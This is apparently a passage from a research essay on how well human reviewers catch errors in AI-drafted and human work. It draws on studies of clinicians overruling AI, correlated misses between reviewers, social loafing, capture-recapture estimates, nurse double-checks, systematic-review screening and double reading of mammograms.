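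Medicine has some evidence that skills fade in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so patients or workloads may also have changed. The doctors' ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which the study didn't measure, may have declined by a larger or smaller amount.

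Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the person who checks the computer's decisions has "an impossible task" that practice can't make possible. This is still only partly true for many language-model tasks, because looking up a figure takes less skill than writing the report. The problem grows as the AI takes on judgments that the reviewer couldn't have made.

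### Rejecting correct work

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first answered wrongly rejected CORA's correct answer 36% of the time, and 66% of the time when none of CORA's sources seemed to support that answer.

In the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians ended with the correct answer in 31 of those 92 cases, a detection rate of 34%. But they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or about 10%. Their final accuracy was therefore 82.6%, above the 70.8% they managed alone but below CORA's own 87.5%.

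If *f* is the share of correct answers that a reviewer turns into wrong ones, review improves on the AI only when

*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *f*.

With this study's values for *d* and *f*, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 24% of the time, but CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. A reviewer who can look up the right answer should have a much lower *f*, so the threshold will vary widely between tasks.

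This fits the older evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments used AI systems that gave a label or a score, not a written argument.

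Trials with language models have since given partly different results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. Clinicians in a trial by Everett and colleagues also improved with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI training and better-designed workflows may explain the stronger recent results. But *AI Consilium* notes that doctors with AI didn't automatically outperform the AI alone in either the later GPT-4 trial or the one by Everett and colleagues. Recent trials therefore give better evidence that AI helps doctors than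 that doctors improve on the AI's answers. Trials that use written cases may overstate the AI's ability, because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts and written them down.

In everyday practice, doctors often ignore or rewrite what an AI gives them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI had drafted. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects nearly always edited the drafts they did use, in sharp contrast to Biro's experiment. These edits don't necessarily show distrust, since the drafts also tended to be longer than what clinicians would have written. In a British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of family doctors who used AI to take notes said they corrected nearly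 all of the notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. A specialist trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

Rejecting an AI's conclusion may also be reasonable when the reviewer can't see the evidence for it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical for this reason.

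It is harder to tell whether people check AI's work more strictly than each other's. Chen and Stratton's code reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of changes after agents arrived, but this may be because the reviewers became stricter or because the code got worse. To find out which, researchers would have to show reviewers the same work labeled as AI's or as a person's.

Wrong advice does little harm in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The pathologists' detection rate could be lower than 90%, because they may have been wrong anyway in many of the other 108. But they did much better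 than Dratsch's radiologists, even though the AI's errors were rare.

### What sets the detection rate

The studies count different things as catching an error, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Reviewers | What counted as catching the error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 20% to 46%, by experience |
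| 20 doctors editing replies, in epocrates | Adequate correction of the draft | 25% to 35% |
| 46 physicians, in Chanda and colleagues | Correct final answer despite CORA's wrong one | 34% |
| 22 trained physicians with flawed GPT-4o advice | Correct first diagnosis | About 62% (estimate) |
| Clinicians reviewing dictated notes, in *For the record* | Fall in clinically significant errors | 88% |

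Speech-recognition software produced the dictated notes, and human review, not necessarily by one person, reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such software often produces words that make no sense in context, and a doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say. Omissions may be harder to spot here too, according to *For the record*.

Whether a reviewer catches an AI's error seems to depend most on what the reviewer already knows. When CORA was wrong but the physician's first answer was right, the physician ended with the right answer 65% of the time. In the 44 decisions where both were wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer.

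This is worrying for anyone who asks an AI for help because she doesn't know the answer. The pension fund's analyst is better off, since she can look up the revenue even if she didn't already know it. If she caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, her colleague would receive 14 of the 20 errors in the fund's hundred briefs instead of eight. She could probably prevent most of that by looking up all ten figures, including the ones that seem right.

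## When does a second person catch what the first missed?

Of the 20 errors in the pension fund's hundred briefs, only the eight that the analyst missed reach her colleague. The value of his review depends on how many of those eight he finds, and his success rate on them may differ a lot from his rate on errors in general.

Write *d*₁ for the analyst's detection rate, *d*₂ for the rate her colleague would achieve on the untouched drafts, and *d*₂′ for his rate on the errors she missed. A share *q* of drafts contain an error, 1 − *d*₁ of those errors get past her, and 1 − *d*₂′ of the remainder get past him too. The number of escaped errors per draft is therefore

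*q*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂′).

Using *d*₂ in place of *d*₂′ works only if the two reviewers' misses are independent, so that an error she overlooked is no harder for him to catch than any other. If both have a detection rate of 0.6 and their misses are independent, the expected rate of escaped errors is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.032, or about three in a hundred briefs. The table shows the effect of a lower *d*₂′ if he spends 15 minutes on each brief.

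| *d*₂′ | Errors he catches, of 8 | Errors that escape | His hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | – |

He could be an equally good reviewer in every row, with a *d*₂ of 0.6. The rows differ only in how much his misses overlap with hers.

### Hard errors and shared mistakes

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without sharing any habits, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that ten of the 20 errors are easy, such as a revenue figure with an extra zero, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other ten are hard, such as a plausible figure from the wrong column, and the chance is 30%. Each reviewer would find 12 of the 20 on the untouched drafts. But the analyst leaves one easy error and seven hard ones, and her colleague can expect to find only three of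 those eight. His *d*₂′ is therefore 0.375, and five errors escape instead of 3.2.

More generally, if both reviewers have the same chance of finding any given error, but that chance varies between errors, the share that both miss is

(1 − average chance)² + variance of the chance.

In the example this is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or five errors in 20. The first term is the result if the reviewers miss errors independently, and the second can only add to it. The second term matters more for good reviewers, because the first is then small. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* analyzes cases in which some misprints are harder to spot than others. With an average detection rate of 75%, two readings left up to 1.36 times as many errors as independence predicts. With an average of 90%, they left up to 2.08 times as many, and after a third reading the ratio was 6.1.

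People can also make the same mistake because they misunderstand the same thing. The best-known test of this comes from software. Engineers hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

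Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Based on the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times. One pair shows how misleading *d*₂ can be. Program 20 was right on 99.9% of all cases, yet it failed on all 323 cases where program 8 failed, even though their programmers had attended different universities.

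The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and tests catch one-off slips and leave common misconceptions. A first reviewer may filter a draft in the same way.

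A second version can still be worth having even when failures are far from independent. Based on the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million cases, and two picked at random failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, two programs would have failed together on less than one case. Still, the second program was right in about 98% of the cases where the first was wrong.

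The participants were students who wrote programs of at most about a thousand lines for a single problem, and writing a program isn't the same as reviewing one. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. The question has become practical again. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with many versions of the same program.

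When people miss things through lapses of attention, their misses can be nearly independent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. In the first of two experiments, others believed they were inspecting in sequence with a partner whose marks they couldn't see. Together the pairs found 70.9%, in about twice the time. The first inspectors found about 50% of the targets and the second 46% (*d*₂ ≈ 0.46), so independent misses would give a joint rate of 73%. The second inspectors found about 42% of the targets the first had missed (*d*₂′ ≈ 0.42).

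Recognising an E takes no special knowledge, and the computer had placed the letters at random. Similarly, if an analyst skips a line because her phone rang, almost any second reader could help catch the mistake. But if she thinks the debt figure should leave out leases, a colleague who learned accounting in the same department may well agree with her.

### A second person or more time?

The fund could also spend the colleague's minutes on giving the analyst longer. To compare the two plans, you need to know how detection grows with time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a rule from search theory, in which a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds an error with probability

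1 − exp(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute is worth less than the one before, but with enough time the reviewer finds everything. That last part is unrealistic for people with misconceptions, so suppose that each reviewer also has a blind spot, a set of errors that she won't find however long she looks. Let it cover 30% of all errors, and let *k* be five minutes, which is Lijo's example value. These numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

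One reviewer who works for 20 minutes finds 0.7 × (1 − *e*⁻⁴), or 69% of the errors. Nearly all the rest are in her blind spot, so more time would find few of them. Two reviewers who work for ten minutes each find 61% individually. If their blind spots are independent, they both miss 0.395 × 0.395 = 16% of the errors and together find 84%. If their blind spots are identical, together they find 69%, the same as one reviewer working for 20 minutes. Without any blind spots, either plan finds 98%.

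However, this leaves out the time the second person needs to learn the work. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programmers spent an average of 5.4 hours just reading the specification. The colleague has to learn what the committee wants from the brief and where the filings are. In the table, his preparation comes out of the same 20 minutes, and the remaining time is split equally.

| Use of 20 minutes | Independent blind spots | Identical blind spots | No blind spots |
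|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 20 minutes | 69% | 69% | 98% |
| Two reviewers, 10 minutes each | 84% | 69% | 98% |
| 5 minutes of preparation, then 7.5 each | 79% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 minutes of preparation, then 5 each | 69% | 61% | 86% |

Even when two reviewers have independent blind spots, ten minutes of preparation cancels the advantage of adding the second reviewer. Preparation hurts more when time is short. With ten minutes in total, five of them spent on preparation, two reviewers find 48% of the errors, while one reviewer working alone for the full ten minutes finds 61%.

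In practice, reviewers' blind spots presumably overlap in part. If two reviewers share half of theirs, and each has ten minutes and no preparation, together they find 80%, which is much closer to the result for independent blind spots than for identical ones. So a colleague doesn't need to think very differently from the analyst to be useful, as long as the analyst has had enough time and the colleague doesn't need much to get started.

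In the fund's case, the first reviewer hasn't had time to look up four of the ten figures. She could still catch an error in those herself, so the fund should probably have her check them before it pays anyone else to read the page. Once she has checked all ten, the next quarter of an hour is better spent on a second person's review.

### More false alarms

If either reviewer can reject a figure, the second adds false alarms as well as catches. The hundred briefs contain a thousand figures, of which 980 are right. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of those, one reviewer raises about 20 false alarms and two raise about 39. At ten minutes each, the extra false alarms take a little over three hours. Cymek's pairs also made more false marks than people working alone, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6.

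The fund could instead reject a figure only when both reviewers flag it. That would nearly eliminate false alarms, but with the easy and hard errors described earlier, it would also cut the errors caught from 15 to 9, fewer than the analyst catches alone. It makes more sense to have somebody look up the answer whenever either reviewer doubts a figure. Knight and Leveson describe a similar approach in a Swedish railway system, which ran two separate programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed.

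A second reviewer who changes figures without such a step has less room for mistakes than the first, because a review improves the work only if it removes more errors than it adds. The analyst starts with errors in 20% of briefs and finds 60% of them, so her review helps if she adds errors to fewer than 15% of the sound briefs. Her colleague starts with errors in only 8%. If he finds 37.5% of those, his review makes the work worse if he adds errors to more than about 3% of the sound briefs.

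### Less effort from each

The calculations so far assume that people work as hard in a pair as they do alone. When people put in less effort because they are working with others, psychologists call it social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, the loafing disappeared and pairs did better than individuals.

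A 25% drop in each person's detection rate shouldn't by itself erase the benefit of a second person. If people working alone find 60% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 45%, the pair still finds 70% together, provided their misses are independent. If pairs did no better than individuals, either people working alone were already catching nearly nine failures in ten, or the partners tended to skip the same checks.

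Loafing seems to depend on what people know about each other's work. Cymek's first experiment, where nobody saw a partner's marks, found no sign of it. In the second experiment, the inspectors who went second saw highly reliable marks that supposedly came from a partner but were scripted. They searched each image for 7.0 seconds on average, compared with 8.9 for those who went first and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that seeing the marks made people search less than they would have alone. The first inspectors may even have tried harder because someone would see their work, though that result just missed significance. In an earlier document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, people who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people who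 followed a less reliable one did not.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more general case against adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, where he warned after September 11 that more guards at nuclear sites could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms as "common-mode error", "social shirking" and "overcompensation". In a common-mode error, one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as when a guard is working for the attackers. Social shirking is leaving the job to others, and overcompensation is taking more risks because there is a backup. An analyst who skims a brief because a colleague will read it is doing some of both. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three mechanisms. In an economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, free-riding can also make a system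 with more backups less reliable.

Sagan's figures illustrate how adding guards could reduce protection. As Bunn (2004) describes them in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, compared with 94% if neither shirked. Three are 83% effective, five are 56% effective, and six provide no protection. Bunn objects that no public data show how strong these effects are. He also shows that the result depends heavily on the form of the assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total protection passes 90% with three guards and declines only slowly after five.

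Even in Sagan's harsher version, the second guard helps and problems begin with the third. Research on software inspection offers some support for stopping at two. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a controlled experiment in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found only slightly more than two did. That could be because of loafing, or because the defects that two people miss are hard for anyone to find.

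### Estimating the errors that are left

Two independent checks also produce a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, explains the method with two proofreaders who read the same book separately. Suppose it has *M* misprints, and the readers notice any given one with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first should find about *Mp*₁ misprints, the second *Mp*₂, and, if they are independent, both should find the same *Mp*₁*p*₂. Call the numbers they actually find *A*, *B* and *C*. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the unknown probabilities, so that

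*M* ≈ *AB*/*C*.

Subtracting the *A* + *B* − *C* misprints that they have found between them leaves an estimate of

(*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*

misprints that neither noticed. Biologists call this capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. A large overlap suggests that few animals remain uncaught.

Suppose the analyst finds 12 errors in a long report and her colleague, working from the same unmarked draft, finds 10. Six of these errors are the same, so together they have found 16 different ones. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20, so about four errors should be left.

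But the estimate covers only errors that the two had a chance of finding. If the report also contains eight errors in a blind spot they share, *A*, *B* and *C* don't change, so the estimate is still four when the true number is 12. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, each reviewer would find 12 of the 20 on the untouched drafts, with nine in common. The formula then gives 12 × 12/9 = 16 errors, of which they have found 15, leaving an estimate of one remaining error when there are five. The overlap shows that he found nine of her 12, or 75%, but he found only three of the eight she missed, or 37.5%.

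The formula also has trouble with small numbers. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that it gives no answer if the readers have no finds in common. A correction by the statistician Chapman, (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1)/(*C* + 1) − 1, avoids this. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections and judged six estimators by whether each led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's was the best of the six for two inspectors, and it did better than the common practice of never inspecting again.

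Tests on real documents are less encouraging. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the defect estimates were substantially too low. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents with naturally occurring defects, the estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after a second, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

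The method also requires the colleague to work without seeing the analyst's marks. If he confirms her findings, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. If he skips what she marked and searches elsewhere, the estimate grows. When they check separately, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so a high estimate is a good reason to check the report again, but the report may still contain errors when the estimate is low.

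## What has a second human check achieved where it was measured?

Hospitals, research teams and breast-screening programmes used second checks long before language models existed, and some have measured what the second person adds. In most of these studies people checked other people's work, so the results apply to AI drafts only by analogy. The studies still show what happens when the second checker is busy, has already heard the first person's answer, or has done the same check many times that day.

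### Two nurses and one dose

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before they are given. The classic test of this rule is a 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues, described in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019), a review of 13 studies. The trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit over 46 weeks. One ward switched from double-checking to single-checking, another did the reverse, and the third double-checked throughout. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking.

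If the trial is right, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors, which is less than one error per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that Kruse's team questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. The estimate is also uncertain. Errors became rarer on all three wards during the study, perhaps because the nurses knew they were being studied, and the researchers learned of some kinds of error only if staff chose to report them.

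Later results vary widely. In a Finnish hospital where Härkänen and colleagues observed 1,058 doses, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. In Modic and colleagues' trial of insulin injections, the odds were 28% lower. But when the analysis accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the reduction shrank to 15%, which could be chance. The insulin trial was also biased in favour of double-checking, because nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors, while researchers searched the other group's records.

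Comparisons without random assignment can make double-checking look more effective than it is. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) found omitted doses in 11 of 260 prescriptions with a double-check and 27 of 192 without one. The paper describes the resulting ratio of 0.30 as a 30% reduction, but it is a 70% reduction. Nurses who had time to record a double-check may also have been working quieter shifts, which could explain some of the difference. In the survey *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Yet units without any double-check were not clearly worse than those that checked everything, which makes it doubtful that the checks explain the difference.

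Koyama and colleagues rated only three of the 13 studies they reviewed as good. One was the Finnish study, one was a simulation with no significant overall result, and the third measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. No study measured harm to patients. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checks don't work.

A simulation by Douglass and colleagues suggests that a second check can catch more errors. It gave 43 pairs of nurses a task with a wrong dose and a wrong drug hidden in it. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose and all of them caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. But the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of the rules. Two-thirds of the double-check pairs still missed the wrong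 dose, and in some pairs the second nurse reassured a colleague who had been right to worry.

### What nurses do when the rules require two

A study at a children's hospital in Sydney found that nurses rarely made the independent second checks that hospital policy required. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. The policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and told nurses not to share details of the medicine beforehand. Nurses independently checked 36 of these doses (1%). For 92.5%, the check was primed, meaning that the second nurse had been given such details beforehand, and for the other 6.5% it was incomplete or missing.

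The required double-checks made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are much higher than Kruse's partly because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise, and double-checking could have lowered the odds of an error by up to 35%. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

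For the other 1,577 doses, the nurses could decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with these optional checks and 37 without, and the odds of an error were 29% lower after adjustment for other differences. Nearly all the optional checks were primed too, so priming alone can't explain why the required ones achieved so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to double-check, which suggests that they did so when they were unsure. A second person may help more when there is a particular doubt to settle than when a rule requires a signature. However, the doses the nurses chose to check may have been safer for other reasons.

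Checks can be superficial even when assessors are watching. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of staff at Lausanne University Hospital to prepare an opioid for a mannequin. The hospital requires an independent double-check for these drugs. The researchers planted four errors, including an expired bottle and an allergy noted in the patient's record, and 55% to 63% of pairs noticed each one. Assessors also scored the double-check on seven items: patient, drug, dose, route, time, looking at the original prescription, and speaking aloud. The median pair completed one of the seven. Nearly half verified the dose, but only 24% verified the patient's identity and 9% the route. The exercise had no single-check group, so it can't show how many errors the checks caught.

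A completed check can also fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines could have been corrected at the double-check, but all reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and approved it. More training in following the procedure would help only with the other 15.

In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or rush these checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no colleague free, and believing that the dose was low-risk. These are mostly problems of staffing and workspace, which a stricter policy wouldn't solve.

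Of the 274 Swiss oncology nurses who answered Schwappach and colleagues' survey, 94% were convinced that double-checking, as their own unit did it, was beneficial. Yet 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, and 28% called the check a superficial routine. About 30% said that some colleagues relied too much on the other person, but 15% said they did so themselves.

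The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied to the review by Koyama and colleagues with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which defends judicious use of the checks. That seems reasonable for a few dangerous drugs if somebody makes sure the checks are really independent. But it's a poor defence of the routine in Sydney, where policy required independent checks and nurses almost never made them.

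### Two people reading the same studies

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that bears on a question. They search databases, screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts for relevant studies, and copy the results of those studies into tables. The usual standard is for two people to screen independently and settle disagreements by discussion.

*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) gathered four evaluations of screening by one person, covering 23 screenings by nine people. A lone screener missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced screeners and 13% for the three with less experience. The person who missed 58% (11 of 19 studies) had screened papers for more than two years.

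Some missed studies matter much more than others. Two of the evaluations recalculated the reviews' combined results (meta-analyses) without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three of seven cases, all from the screener who had missed the 11 studies, and little or not at all in the other four, all from experienced screeners. The evaluation with the worst result also suggested that the wording of the review question matters. Its experienced screener missed nothing in the review with the narrowest question, which concerned one population, one treatment and one pathogen.

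These figures probably understate what a lone screener misses. In three of the four evaluations, the answer key was the result of double screening. A study that both screeners overlooked wasn't in the key, so missing it didn't count as an error, and the pair had a perfect score by definition.

Polya's formula roughly estimates how many relevant studies both screeners missed. In Edwards (2002), the evaluation that contributed the most screenings, four people screened six sets of records, with two people per set. In a set with 24 relevant studies, one person missed five and the other missed one, so both found 18. The formula's estimate of the number neither found is 5 × 1/18, or about 0.3. The total over all six sets is about 0.7 studies, compared with 156 that at least one person found. Individually, the screeners missed 8%. The estimate will be too low if some abstracts mislead everyone,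 but it suggests that two independent screeners find nearly all relevant studies when the criteria are clear.

Waffenschmidt and colleagues therefore accept a single experienced screener for rapid reviews, which trade some completeness for speed. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reached comparable results, and notes that a project team may also find missed studies in other ways. The guidance in *Paper 2* is more cautious and recommends that, if resources allow, a second person check everything the first has excluded. The second person's time is best spent on these exclusions because nobody will look at a wrongly excluded paper again, whereas somebody will later read a wrongly included one in full.

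Reviewers make errors more often when extracting data than when screening. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) brought together studies that found error rates of 8% to 42%, depending on the review and the outcome, and errors in half of the reviews in another sample. Median error rates were between 24% and 28% at every level of experience, though experienced people tended to work faster. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a similar error rate of about 30% for people extracting data alone, but this counts "any small discrepancy" from the reference as an error, so many of these errors are probably trivial.

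Mathes and colleagues found only one direct comparison of ways to use a second person. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) extracted data from 30 trials in two ways, either with two people working independently or with one person extracting the data and another verifying them. This is close to a comparison of independent and primed checks, and the independent pair made fewer errors. Mathes and colleagues call the difference of 21.7% a risk difference in their text and a relative difference in the notes to their table. It is probably relative, because their text gives 52.9% for inaccuracies alone, and the risk difference for one type of error can hardly exceed that for all errors. A relative difference would mean about a fifth fewer errors. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, and neither method gave combined results that differed significantly from the reference in any of six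 meta-analyses.

### Two readers of a mammogram

In routine breast screening, double reading typically means that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with arbitration if they disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested another arrangement, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The first reader was sometimes an AI.

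The study used past mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer confirmed by pathology. The rest had two years of normal follow-up. Five radiologists and a commercial AI, Breast-SlimView, made the first readings. Four other radiologists then each read every woman's images once, a random half after the AI and the other half after a radiologist. In a random half of cases, the researchers also told them whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist. All marks appeared as plain boxes, so their appearance didn't reveal the source. This made 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

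| First reading | Number | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| False alarm | 394 | Cleared 193 |
| Cancer found | 316 | Dismissed 13 |
| Healthy breast passed | 998 | Added 55 false alarms |

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors, or 48%, and turned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, or 5%, into errors. About one in four of their changes made the result worse. By the test used earlier for reviewers of AI answers, a reader with these rates improves accuracy only if more than about 10% of the first readings are wrong, and here 25% were. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the second readers recovered a net total of only seven cancers.

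The benefit depended on who read first. The "alone" columns below show first readers' averages over the whole sample, so the before-and-after comparison is approximate.

| First reader | Cancers found, alone | Cancers found, after second reader | Healthy breasts passed, alone | Healthy breasts passed, after second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

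The paper's abstract reports the AI's results after the second reading as if the AI had achieved them alone. A second radiologist who followed a colleague found more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms, while one who followed the AI mainly cleared false alarms. If the same rates held in a screening population with six cancers per 1,000 women, and each woman counted once, a second reader following a radiologist would find about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and raise nine more false alarms. A second reader following the AI would find about 0.1 more cancers per 1,000 and clear a net 80 false alarms.

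Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised so many false alarms. But the radiologists were more willing to overrule the AI than another radiologist. When the first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a radiologist. The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which gave them reason to be sceptical. They dismissed 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

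Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had found, but they dismissed none that a fellow radiologist had marked. Many of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

Second readers seemed to do better when they knew who had read first. The paper reports a "correction rate" of 19.1% when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). It defines this rate as "the proportion of cases in which R2 corrected an error made by R1", where R1 and R2 are the first and second readers. The published counts show that second readers corrected 48% of first readers' errors, so the rate must also include women whose first reading was right. The test statistic fits 84 corrections in 440 cases with disclosure and 60 in 440 without, where a case is one second reader's reading of one woman. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a second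 reader catches. Those 440 cases also appear to combine AI and human first readings, although the abstract attributes the whole effect to disclosing that the first reader was AI. The comparison is still useful because assignment was random, and in the adjusted model, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42%.

About 39% of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in routine screening, which may have made the readers more vigilant. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the study tested only one AI at one threshold. Sossavi and colleagues warn against treating the correction rates as estimates for real programmes. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, as the two readers agreed in 84% of readings according to the counts but 86.6% according to the text. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

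### Why the results differ

In the pension fund example, *d*₂′ is the share of the analyst's missed errors that her colleague catches. Some of these studies allow a rough estimate of a similar figure, if we assume that the second person accounts for the whole difference between one check and two.

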